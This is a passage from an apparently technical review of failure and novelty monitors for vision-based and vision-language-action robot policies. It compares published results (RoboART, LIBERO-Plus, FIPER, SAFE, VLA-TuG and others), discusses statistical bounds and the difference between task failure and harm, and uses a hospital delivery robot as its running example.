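Because all three are shares of all images, the availability cost is easy to misread. A cost of 0.311 means that the monitors rejected 31% of all images, which is 39% of the images that the network got right. The last two columns of this table make that conversion for the 2,212 ordinary test images, which show 79 runways that the network had never seen:

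| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Appearance | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Position + appearance | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| Position + internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% |
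| Appearance + internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors catch about half of the network's errors, but they reject 41% of all images to do so. Rejecting 41% of images at random would catch 41% of the errors. The network is wrong on about 18% of the images that the monitors accept, compared with 20% of all images when it has no monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

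The appearance monitor did hardly better than chance on these images, rejecting 20% of those the system got wrong and 19% of those it got right. Only the internal monitor clearly distinguished the two groups.

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths, which made 15 corrupted versions of the whole test set. The damage doesn't alter the recorded position, so they tested only the other two monitors. These are some of the results for the appearance monitor:

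| Corruption | Network's error rate | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Slight extra brightness | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
| Heavy frosted blur | 41% | 70% | 73% |

In heavy fog the monitor caught nearly all the network's errors, but it also needlessly rejected 67% of all images, which was 94% of those the network handled correctly. The monitor was in effect detecting fog, which raised the network's error rate only from 20% to 29%, so the network had handled most of the rejected images correctly.

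Medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, caused the opposite failure. It nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor still rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as with no damage. Four simple statistics barely change under this kind of blur, and the monitor missed 84% of the errors.

The appearance monitor couldn't pick out the individual images the network got wrong. Under each of the 15 corruptions, it rejected them at a rate at most six percentage points above its rate for images the network got right. It was much better at measuring the setting as a whole. Ranking the corruptions by how many images the monitor rejects and by the network's error rate gives a rank correlation of about 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This figure somewhat overstates the monitor's usefulness, because stronger versions of the same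 damage naturally score higher on both measures. Even so, a sharp rise in rejections was usually a sign that the network was making more errors in that setting.

The internal monitor, by contrast, did best on ordinary images and poorly on damaged ones. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the internal monitor caught only 6% of those errors. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend first filtering out clearly abnormal images by appearance, then using the internal monitor for the finer decisions.

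### Predicting success rates from edited photographs

The best evidence in favour of visual similarity comes from a method that uses it to forecast how a whole setting will go. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, wanted to predict how often a robot arm would succeed under changed conditions before anyone ran it there. Their method, RoboART, has five steps:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs, and have an image-editing model change one factor in each, following a written instruction such as "add a person close to the table".
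2. Produce four edited versions of each image, and have a vision-language model choose the most accurate one or discard all four. The team aimed for a set of 100 edited images per factor.
3. Compute an embedding of each edited image with the policy's own encoder, and its average cosine distance to the 5 or 10 most similar ordinary images.
4. Flag the image as an anomaly if this distance is above a threshold.
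5. Predict a success rate of 1 − α, where α is the share of edited images flagged.

The threshold is much lower than it would be for an alarm. Both policies the team tested succeeded in about 65% of ordinary runs, so the team set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images. If 60 of the 100 images with a blue table exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate with that table is 40%.

The share of odd-looking images need not match the share of failed runs, so the team compared the two on a real arm that grasps objects from a table. They varied twelve factors: three colours of light (red, green and blue), the same three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and the height of the table. Each policy made at least 20 runs per factor, for a total of more than 500 runs.

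RoboART's predictions were good, with a rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates of 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. RoboART correctly predicted that raising or lowering the table would reduce the success rate far more than a person standing nearby, though most people would probably have guessed the opposite. Changing the table height by only a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

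Majumdar and colleagues describe errors of this size as roughly within the noise of a success rate measured over 20 runs. That is fair for the first policy. If the true success rate is 50%, a measurement over 20 runs is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect forecast would have shown nearly as large an error as RoboART's. The second policy's error of 0.19 is about twice that, and noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

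RoboART also predicted differences between the policies, such as the second policy's greater sensitivity to blue light. It can do this because it uses each policy's own embeddings, whereas the aircraft's appearance monitor uses only the image.

Before buying the warehouse robot, a hospital could use this method to add drip stands and dim lamps to photographs from the warehouse and see which changes produce the most unusual inputs for the policy. This would cost almost nothing and pose no risk to patients. Majumdar and colleagues used their predictions to choose what to train on. They collected about an hour of extra demonstrations in each of the three settings where they predicted the worst performance, and success rates there rose two- to sevenfold.

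The evidence is weaker for a monitor in operation. When the team replaced the edited images with real ones from the changed settings, the average error doubled to 0.20 for the first policy and was 0.21 for the second. They point out that these forecasts are noisier because they had only about 20 real images per factor, compared with 100 edited ones. That explanation is reasonable, but these figures are the more relevant ones because a robot's camera supplies real images. A threshold that flags a third of ordinary images is also useless as an alarm for single runs. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the study didn't test whether the runs above it are the ones that fail.

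The edits can also be unrealistic. Changing the lighting doesn't move the shadows as it would in reality, and an object added to the views from two cameras can have a different shape in each. RoboART uses only the first image of each run. Most importantly, it can only account for visible changes. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an object that becomes heavier but looks the same. The hospital's polished floor is a similar kind of change.

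### Changing one factor at a time

RoboART's table-height results suggest that a visual change and its effect can differ greatly in size. Several recent studies allow a broader comparison because they start from tasks that a VLA does well and change only one factor.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study. It tested ten VLA variants on simulated tabletop tasks with seven kinds of change. The table below gives the average drop in success rate across the ten, and the success rates of a newer model from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) on the same benchmark. The descriptions of visibility are rough judgements, not measurements.

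| Change | How it looks in the images | Average drop, ten VLAs (percentage points) | Success rate, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background textures | Most of the scene looks different | 23 | 93.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | No difference | 25 | 80.1% |
| Light | Most of the scene looks different | 30 | 98.3% |
| Layout of objects | Part of the scene looks different | 30 | 82.1% |
| Blur and other sensor noise | The whole image looks worse | 40 | 84.0% |
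| Starting pose of the arm | Only the arm looks different | 60 | 66.0% |
| Viewpoint of the outside camera | The whole scene shifts | 62 | 69.7% |

Repainting the scene has the smallest effect in the older models and a small effect in the newer one. A different starting pose changes much less of the image but has one of the largest effects. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports the same order for another new model, with success rates of about 95% under changed light, 94% with new backgrounds, 66% from a new camera viewpoint and 61% from new starting poses. It cautions that the categories differ in difficulty. Nobody has shown that a "modest" change of light is comparable to a "modest" change of pose, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order is harder to dismiss because it recurs across models.

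Moving a camera is harmful and visibly changes the images. An embedding score would probably detect the change, but the four simple statistics used by the aircraft's appearance monitor might not.

Policies differ widely around these averages. Changed light lowered the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera by 11 percentage points, and that of a version with only an outside camera by 27 points. Fei and colleagues think the wrist camera gives the policy a stable close-up view that light affects less. To test this, they replaced the outside camera's images with pure black. With only the wrist camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. Any sensible novelty score would be very high for a black image, so a high score does not always mean that the policy will fail.

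Fei and colleagues also split the layout changes into two kinds. Adding unrelated objects to the table lowered success only slightly for five of the models, while moving the target object lowered it a lot. Yet an extra cereal box could easily change more of the image than moving a bowl by a hand's width. They conclude that the policies had learned where the object usually was more than what it looked like.

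Behaviour can also go wrong with no change in the images. In one test, the team left the scene unchanged but asked the robot to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry on with the original task. Any novelty score based only on camera images would have been normal at the start of these runs.

Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action*, found another case in which the starting image looks the same. They tested eight public VLAs in a simulated robot cell, changing eight of its features singly and in planned combinations that let them separate the main effects. The two most damaging changes were a different gripper and a rotated base frame (the coordinate system in which the arm interprets its commands). With the frame rotated by 45° or 90°, a command to move forward sends the arm off to the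 side. All eight policies succeeded in 70% to 95% of runs in their training setup. With only the frame rotated, one succeeded in 45% of runs, one in 2%, and the other six in none. Several policies kept high success rates when neither the gripper nor the frame changed.

Other simulations support the finding about light. In *RoboLab* (2026), policies succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs despite new shadows, new colour temperatures and a 500-fold change in brightness, but success often depended on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position. A hospital's night lighting may therefore be less of a problem for a modern policy than a wrist camera that a cleaner has knocked. This doesn't necessarily apply to a robot that has to notice patients in the dark, because patients, unlike bowls on a table, can move into its path.

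Tests on real robots are rarer and smaller. Gupta and colleagues covered the work surface with a black cloth and ran two policies, ten times per object. The policy that swept rubbish was barely affected, while the policy that put pens and markers into a cup failed completely. A score based only on the change in appearance could not have predicted both results.

Ten runs are enough to reveal a total loss of performance, but they can easily miss a moderate one. According to *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026), a comparison with 10 runs per condition has only a 12% chance of detecting a fall in the true success rate from 70% to 40%. With 40 runs per condition, the chance is 72%. Results can also vary widely when nothing has changed. Hwang and colleagues evaluated OpenVLA twice in the same setup, and it succeeded in 14 of 20 runs in one evaluation and 19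 of 20 in the other. When a small study reports that a policy was "robust" to a new background, the policy's success rate may still have fallen substantially.

### The case for acting on unfamiliarity anyway

One good defence of novelty monitors against these results is that they are a precaution. Dario and colleagues accept that their appearance monitor rejects many images that the network would have handled, but argue that this is tolerable because such conditions are rare. If an aircraft meets heavy fog once a year and a pilot can land it by hand, rejecting the fog images does little harm when the network would have coped, and may prevent a disaster when it would not.

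Using the fallback as a precaution in unfamiliar conditions works only if those conditions are rare and the fallback is safe. Fog is common at some airports. Hospitals are dim every night, and a robot that stops in every dim corridor will soon block a bed. Precaution also depends on the monitor reacting to dangerous changes, and the frosted blur example shows that it may fail to. A monitor can raise far too many alarms in one setting and far too few in another, so frequent false alarms are not evidence that it errs on the safe side.

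Another reason to use a novelty score is that there is often no failure data to learn from. Guérin and colleagues want engineers to grade monitors on the model's errors, which is easy with labelled photographs. The makers of the warehouse robot have 300 runs without a collision, so they have no examples of the event they most want to predict. They can still compute a novelty score, because it requires only ordinary images, and they have plenty of those.

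Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much this lack of data matters. For each of nine threats, they compared four sources of data for setting alarm thresholds on 24 monitors of image classifiers: ordinary images alone, ordinary images plus examples of the threat to come, ordinary images plus examples of the eight other threats, and all of these together. Thresholds were best when the engineers had examples of the threat to come. Without them, the best choice was to use ordinary images alone and pick the threshold with the highest g-mean, which is √(share of errors caught × share of correct outputs accepted). Adding examples of the other threats didn't help and sometimes made the thresholds worse.

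These results partly support the makers of novelty monitors. If nobody can foresee the change, ordinary data are a better basis for a threshold than a random collection of disasters. But a real hospital won't have examples of unexpected changes in advance, and Dang and colleagues warn that many published results may be too optimistic because they use either test data that resemble the tuning data or measures that don't depend on a threshold.

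Missing data also limit what a maker can claim in a safety case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that no set of images can represent everything outside a model's intended use, so engineers can't give an absolute figure for how many out-of-scope situations a novelty detector catches. The paper presents simple checks as more promising. In its example, use outside Germany accounts for half of the cases in which a vehicle component is out of scope, and a location check detects at least 99% of these. The location check alone therefore detects at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases (0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495).

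Detecting unfamiliar images helps someone decide whether a safety result still applies, a benefit that the error counts don't measure. If the hospital's images match nothing in the warehouse recordings, the warehouse runs provide little direct evidence about the hospital. An alarm correctly indicates this lack of evidence, even if the policy turns out to work perfectly in the hospital. Familiar images don't establish that the safety result still applies, as the rotated base frame example shows.

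### Success rates and safety

Hardly any of this research measures unsafe behaviour. Dario and colleagues count badly drawn bounding boxes rather than the bad landings they might cause, and Majumdar, Fei, Hwang and their colleagues count completed tasks. Farid and colleagues come closer in their drone experiments, because their performance measure can reflect near misses.

In the RoboART experiments, the robot's success rate stayed about the same with a person beside the table, but this was the only one of the twelve changes that introduced someone the arm could hit. A monitor that treated the person as an unimportant distraction would correctly predict the success rate but could badly underestimate the risk of injury.

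*ROBOGATE* (2026) records collisions separately from missed grasps. It ran Octo-Small, a small VLA, in 68 simulated scenarios, 20 of them ordinary and 48 with some change, such as low light, clutter or a slippery surface. Collision was the main cause of failure in 4 of the 20 ordinary scenarios (20%) and 10 of the 48 changed ones (21%). The policy failed in every scenario, even the ordinary ones, so we can't infer from these similar rates whether such changes make a competent policy more dangerous.

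The gap exists partly because detecting a change in the rate of rare events, such as collisions, takes many runs. With 40 runs per condition, researchers can fairly reliably detect a fall in success from 70% to 40%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a robot's collision rate from 1% to 3%, they need roughly 760 runs per condition, and they can't ethically do those runs with real people nearby. Simulated or padded stand-ins for people would help, as would recording quantities that can be measured in every run, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person or the robot's speed near one.

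## Predicting failure from the policy's activations and actions

Some engineers monitor the policy instead of the scene, because a policy can work in a repainted room and still fail in one that looks just like its test site. They try to predict whether the current run will fail from either the policy's activations (the numbers its network computes while turning an image into an action) or the actions it plans. The warning has to come early enough for the robot to stop or for a person to step in.

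### Disagreement between successive plans

Most recent policies plan several actions at a time. For example, a policy might output 16 actions, and the robot carries out the first 8 before the policy plans again. The last 8 actions of the old plan then cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. If successive plans keep differing a lot over these shared moments, the policy is probably behaving erratically.

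Seligmann and colleagues use this as one half of their monitor, VLA-FAIL. For one coordinate of the gripper's position, let a₁, …, aₙ be the old plan and b₁, …, bₙ the new plan for the n steps they share. The score is

(1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / v, where v = max bᵢ − min bᵢ

The divisor v is the distance the new plan covers in that time, with a lower limit so that a nearly motionless robot doesn't get a huge score. VLA-FAIL averages the result over three coordinates. Suppose that along one coordinate, the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 cm and the new one puts it at 10, 9 and 8 cm. The average gap is 3 cm and v is 2 cm, so the score is 1.5. Small errors matter less in fast movements, so the same gap during a fast 30 cm sweep would score 0.1.

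Policies sometimes replan for good reasons, so VLA-FAIL smooths the score. Each new value counts for a tenth and the running score for nine tenths. Seligmann and colleagues needed this much smoothing for good detection rates, but it makes the score respond more slowly. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score takes ten decisions to reach 0.65.

An older monitor, STAC, comes from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia and colleagues, 2024). It samples up to 256 possible plans at each decision and compares them with the previous set using the maximum mean discrepancy. This can raise false alarms when the policy has several good options. As the hospital robot approaches a patient, half of its sampled plans may pass on the left and half on the right. Once it has started to the left, nearly all the new plans will go left, so the two sets differ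 greatly although nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues observed this effect when a robot arm sorted blocks into boxes. STAC flagged 9% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones.

### Scatter among the plans

Römer and colleagues instead measure how widely the plans scatter at a single decision. They sample between 30 and 256 plans, divide the space around the robot into cells, and count how many plans put the gripper in each cell at each future step. If p꜀ is the share of plans in cell c, the entropy for that step is

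E = −Σ p꜀ log₂ p꜀

and the score is the sum of E over all the steps in the plan.

Entropy handles a choice between two clear options better than variance does. Suppose 16 of the hospital robot's 32 plans pass a patient 1 metre to the left and 16 pass 1 metre to the right. The entropy is 1 bit and the variance is 1 m². If the plans are instead spread evenly over eight cells, from 0.7 metres left to 0.7 metres right, some lead straight into the patient. The entropy rises to 3 bits but the variance falls to about 0.2 m², so a monitor based on variance would raise the alarm for the two clear options rather than for the scattered plans.

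Neither entropy nor plan disagreement helps when the policy is consistently wrong. A robot that heads steadily for the wrong ward produces plans that have low entropy and agree with one another. Sentinel, the larger monitor that includes STAC, detects a lack of progress on the task by having a vision-language model answer questions about video of the run. The model doesn't use the policy's activations, so it can detect mistakes even when those activations look normal. But large models are slow, and Römer and colleagues object that this kind of monitor raises an alarm only after an error has become visible. That may be soon enough for a robot in the wrong ward, but not for one about to drop a tray of glass vials.

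### FIPER

FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, combines entropy with a novelty score computed by random network distillation on the policy's own embeddings. It raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds. Either score alone would produce more false alarms, because policies can handle some unfamiliar scenes and their plans can scatter briefly during successful runs.

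They tested FIPER on five tasks, three simulated and two with real robots. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows results for the best of the four existing methods, the learned density score by Xu and colleagues.

| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successes falsely flagged | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, density score |
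|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pushing a T-shaped object (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.69 |

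FIPER catches about nine in ten failures but also flags about a third of successful runs. It still does far better than the score based on distance to the nearest cluster of familiar embeddings, which caught 99% of failures but also flagged 76% of successful runs. In the chair task, the distance score flagged every run.

The averages give each task equal weight, so 40 real-robot runs determine two-fifths of the result. Over the three simulated tasks, with 1,500 runs, FIPER averages 0.70 and the density score 0.64. The evidence for requiring both signals also comes mostly from the real-robot tasks. Adding the novelty score to entropy improved balanced accuracy by at most 0.01 in simulation, but raised it from 0.82 to 0.85 in one real task and from 0.80 to 0.96 in the other. These results are encouraging but come from very few runs. Catching all ten failures in the pretzel task, for example,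 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

In two of those ten failures, the team had rotated the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. The difference becomes apparent only when the rope springs back after the robot has put one end down. A monitor that follows the whole run can catch such a change, which a comparison of starting images would miss.

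The real-robot thresholds deserve some suspicion because ten calibration runs are too few to support the confidence levels of up to 0.99 that Römer and colleagues used. For their headline figures, they avoid this problem by giving up the guarantee and using a threshold that treats each time step separately, μ(t) + zσ(t). This is the average score at time t plus a multiple of its standard deviation, where z comes from a normal distribution and is 2.33 at the 0.99 level.

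This formula always returns a threshold, however few runs there are. But ten runs provide almost no information about the top 1% of scores, so the threshold depends mostly on the bell-curve assumption. Even if the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an ordinary score would exceed the nominal 1% limit about 3% of the time at each step if the team used five runs for the average and five for the spread, and an average pretzel run has 55 steps. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm bound doesn't cover this threshold.

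They also tuned each method's window length and threshold type for the best performance across the five tasks, apparently on the same runs they report. This inflates every method's results, perhaps FIPER's most, because it has two windows to tune and the others have one.

### An alarm from either signal

Seligmann and colleagues' VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if *either* plan disagreement or the last-layer Mahalanobis distance exceeds its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both of its scores to exceed theirs. The either-score rule makes sense if the two scores catch different failures, but false alarms can add up. If each threshold allows 5% of successful runs to trigger an alarm, the combined rate can reach 10%, while FIPER's rule stays within 5%. When Römer and colleagues tried the either-score rule with FIPER's two scores and the bell-curve threshold, it caught every failure but correctly recognised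 only 5% of successful runs.

On real robots, VLA-FAIL's combined score was steadier than its parts, though not always better. Seligmann and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a block task that required precision, with the VLA π0.5, plan disagreement alone scored 0.95, the distance alone 0.73, and the combination 0.81. On a cup task with the same VLA, the combination scored 0.63 and beat both parts. STAC varied much more, scoring 0.98 on the cup task and 0.18 on a drawer task with the smaller X-VLA.

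VLA-FAIL also takes little compute, because it uses only the policy's last-layer features and the plans the policy already makes. With 32 samples per decision, the methods that sample many plans, including FIPER's entropy score and STAC, were too slow to run in real time on these VLAs.

### SAFE and learning from failed runs

FIPER and VLA-FAIL need no examples of failure, but *SAFE* (Gu, Ju et al., 2025) trains a single monitor on both failed and successful runs. The monitor covers many tasks, including tasks absent from its training. This approach is based on the observation that a VLA's last-layer activations tend to move into the same region when a run goes wrong, whatever the task. For example, when a simulated robot dropped a pot halfway through a run, its activations entered this "failure zone".

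SAFE is a small network g that reads the activations eₜ at each time step t. One version adds up its outputs:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

The function σ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. Another version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps. In both versions, training raises the score throughout failed runs and lowers it throughout successful ones. This saves a lot of work because nobody has to mark when a run went wrong, but it also means that the early part of a failed run counts as an example of failure even if nothing had gone wrong yet.

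The main measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. SAFE averaged 78.0% on new tasks in simulation, compared with 73.9% for the best alternative, a nearest-neighbour score. The gap was only one percentage point on familiar tasks.

Most of the advantage on new tasks came from one of the four combinations of policy and simulator. In two of the others, a score based on the planned actions did slightly better than either version of SAFE. The learned density score by Xu and colleagues fell from 79.7% on familiar tasks to 71.0% on new ones, which suggests it overfitted the training tasks.

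### SAFE's successors under larger changes

In SAFE's simulated tests, the new tasks came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks. A hospital would also want to know how well SAFE works when the scene and the wording of instructions change. To build SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues keep SAFE's design but rerun the policy with extra objects in view or a reworded instruction, and add those runs to the training and calibration sets. SAFECAST did better than SAFE in all four combinations of policy and setting tested, two in simulation and two on a real robot. The real-robot tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions.

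The comparison with a trivial monitor is less flattering. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught:

| Monitor | F1, real robot with π0 | F1, real robot with π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.73 | 0.77 |

With π0, raising an alarm in every run would have given a higher F1 than SAFECAST did. This is partly because F1 doesn't count successful runs correctly left without an alarm, so constant alarms score well when most runs fail (about 58% did here, judging from the last row). SAFECAST's scores separated failures from successes better than SAFE's on both policies, but a hospital couldn't use a monitor that performs at this level to decide when to interrupt a robot.

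Dang and colleagues found, with image classifiers, that examples of a threat improve alarm thresholds only if the system later faces that same threat. SAFECAST fits that pattern because its added runs include changes similar to some of those in its tests. The hospital robot's makers could add runs with drip stands and dim light, but the benefit might not extend to changes nobody thought to include. They might be able to do some of this in simulation, since Rajaprakash and colleagues report that training the monitor on simulated runs and calibrating it on real ones worked better than using real runs alone.

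Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, instead change how the training data is labelled. Their monitor, VLA-TuG, is an LSTM on a VLA's activations, much like one version of SAFE, but it learns only from the part of a failed run before the failure. They argue that a network trained on activations from after a failure learns to recognise runs that have already failed, which is too late to be useful. In one set of simulated tasks, the other ways of labelling lowered early-detection performance by 24% to 50%.

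Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, used video of each run to mark when the mistake became apparent. An alarm counts as early only if it comes at or before that moment. This test is stricter than SAFE's or FIPER's, where an alarm can count even after the robot has dropped the box.

Each score below is the percentage of failures caught early, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score about 20.

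| Monitor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new skills | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 39.0 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| SAFE (LSTM version) | 62.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 15.9 | 43.0 | 19.6 |
| FailureSpot | 30.4 | 19.6 | not tested | not tested |
| STAC | 24.6 | 21.5 | not tested | not tested |

The Mahalanobis score, which here compares the distance to successful runs with the distance to failed ones, was the best of these monitors on familiar simulated tasks but worse than chance on new skills. A maker who tested it only in the warehouse would miss that failure. VLA-TuG held up best on new skills but still lost over 40% of its score. On a real robot with a new task, none of the monitors was clearly better than random alarms, and VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE disappears if failures are marked one second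 later.

FailureSpot, by Ma and colleagues, reduces the work of labelling by learning first from rough targets computed from the robot's actions, then from exact failure times for only the 15% of runs where its predictions are least certain. Podolinsky and colleagues had no released code to use, so they rebuilt it from the paper, which may partly explain its low scores.

### Error bounds on both sides

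Conformal thresholds limit false alarms but not misses, while VLA-TuG tries to limit both. The user chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate α and the lowest acceptable rate of early detection β. A procedure called Learn then Test looks for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence. For each candidate threshold, it counts the errors on the calibration runs and calculates how likely such good counts would be if the true rates were unacceptable. If no threshold passes, it returns none, so the makers at least learn before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

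According to the abstract, these bounds remained valid on unseen tasks "in up to 86% of runs, versus at most 21% for baselines". Each run is one of 14 repetitions of the whole experiment in simulation. The 86% is 6 out of 7 runs, because the procedure returned no threshold in the other 7. It also refers only to the false-alarm target. The early-detection target was met in 57% to 90% of the runs with a threshold. The baselines are two conformal rules applied to VLA-TuG's own scores. One of them met the 15% false-alarm target in 29% of runs, which is more than the 21% maximum given in the abstract. At the strictest target, 10%, the two rules succeeded in 50% and 36% of runs, while Learn then Test couldn't certify any threshold.

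Much of Learn then Test's remaining advantage comes from its more cautious thresholds. With 80 successful calibration runs and a 15% false-alarm target, it accepts a threshold only if at most 3 runs raise an alarm, whereas an ordinary conformal threshold allows about 11. The wider margin can absorb some change in conditions, but engineers could get a similar margin by setting a lower target for the conformal rule. On unseen tasks, Learn then Test thresholds with a 20% target averaged 15.5% false alarms and caught 37% of failures early. The simpler of the two conformal rules, with a 10% target, averaged 15.6% false alarms and caught 35% of failures early.

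The certified rates are also modest. Together with a 15% limit on false alarms, the procedure could promise only that the monitor catches 15% of failures early, and a monitor that raised alarms in a random 15% of runs could do that. With a 30% limit it could promise 45%. Podolinsky and colleagues convert the two rates into a minimum probability that an alarm is correct:

fβ / (fβ + (1 − f)α)

Here f is the share of runs that fail. In their data more than half of the runs fail, so α = 30% and β = 45% give a minimum of 67%. For a hospital robot that fails in 1 of 100 runs, the same rates give a minimum of 1.5%.

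There had been earlier work on bounding misses. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained failure predictors for a camera-guided drone and a grasping arm, with bounds on both false alarms and misses. They used PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a predictor can do in new environments than in those used to train it. A common form of such a bound, applied to misses, says that with probability at least 1 − δ

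true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate + √((K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

N is the number of training environments in which the policy failed, and K measures how far training moved the predictor from a starting point fixed in advance. With K = 5 and δ = 1%, the square root adds 25 percentage points to the measured miss rate if N is 100, and 8 if N is 1,000.

A useful bound on misses requires many failures. VLA-TuG's calibration sets in simulation each contained about 100 failed runs. Römer and colleagues chose not to use failed runs because provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings. The makers of the warehouse robot have no recorded collisions, so they can't bound the share of collisions that a monitor would miss. Even with many failures, the bound applies only to new environments drawn from the same population as the old ones, and moving from a warehouse to a hospital breaks that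 assumption.

It also makes the alarm rate hard to interpret after a move. In the VLA-TuG experiments, a conformal threshold meant to allow 20% false alarms produced 37% on unseen tasks. If the robot raises more alarms in the hospital than it did in the warehouse, the policy may be failing more often, or its activations may just look different there. The staff would have to count failures to find out which.

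### Task failure and harm

SAFE defines a failed run as one in which the robot doesn't accomplish its task, and the other monitors use much the same definition. A run that ends with a harmless stop in an empty corridor therefore counts as a failure. But if the hospital robot delivers its box on time, the run counts as a success even if the robot knocked a patient's walking frame on the way. If that run is in the training data, SAFE learns to give low scores to the activations from the collision. FIPER, which learns from successful runs, would also treat them as normal.

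Even a perfect predictor of task failure could therefore be a poor safety monitor. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 100 of them fail. It endangers someone in 10 deliveries, of which 4 fail and 6 succeed. The perfect predictor raises 100 alarms, of which 96 involve no danger, and it misses 6 of the 10 dangerous deliveries.

Podolinsky and colleagues sort failures into ten kinds, such as a missed grasp, the wrong object or a lack of progress, so that the response can match the risk. In their real-robot data, 57% of failures were missed grasps. Sorting failures this way is a good idea, but none of the ten kinds is contact with a person. Römer and colleagues also note that some failures matter much more than others. In a warehouse, misplacing an object is often harmless and checking each false alarm costs money, while in surgery an early warning may justify many false alarms.

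Task failure and danger overlap. An arm that jerks between two incompatible plans is a hazard whether or not it finishes the job, and Seligmann and colleagues say that plan disagreement reliably detects many failures in which the robot behaves dangerously. Scattered plans in front of a patient would be a good reason for the robot to slow down. But a policy whose network barely represents a patient's outstretched foot can plan a smooth path straight over it, with ordinary activations, consistent plans and low entropy. The tests described here involve blocks, ropes, chairs and kitchen objects, so they provide almost no evidence about how often this would happen.

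The makers could improve the monitor by labelling a run as failed if the robot touched anyone, or passed within half a metre of a patient at more than a slow walking pace, even if the box arrived. Near misses should be common enough to learn from, unlike collisions. Until someone has trained and tested a monitor this way, the hospital should treat the current monitor's alarms as predictions about deliveries, and rely on separate limits on distance, speed and contact force to protect patients.

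## Testing for changes that images do not show

Limits on speed and distance protect patients only if the robot can stop as quickly as its makers assumed, and that depends on the floor. When grip is what limits braking, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed when braking begins, μ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor, and g is 9.81 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs about 0.19 m to stop if μ is 0.6, a plausible value for dry concrete. If a wet or freshly polished hospital floor lowers μ to 0.2, the robot needs about 0.57 m to stop. Both floors may look much the same in camera images, so the hospital has to test grip some other way.

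### Deliberate probes

The most direct test is to brake on purpose, which the hospital could do at the start of each shift and whenever the cleaners have finished:

1. The robot goes to a straight stretch of corridor with nobody in it.
2. It drives at 1 m/s and then brakes as hard as it can.
3. Its lidar measures how far it travelled while braking. Wheel sensors won't do, because a locked wheel reads as zero speed while the robot is still sliding.
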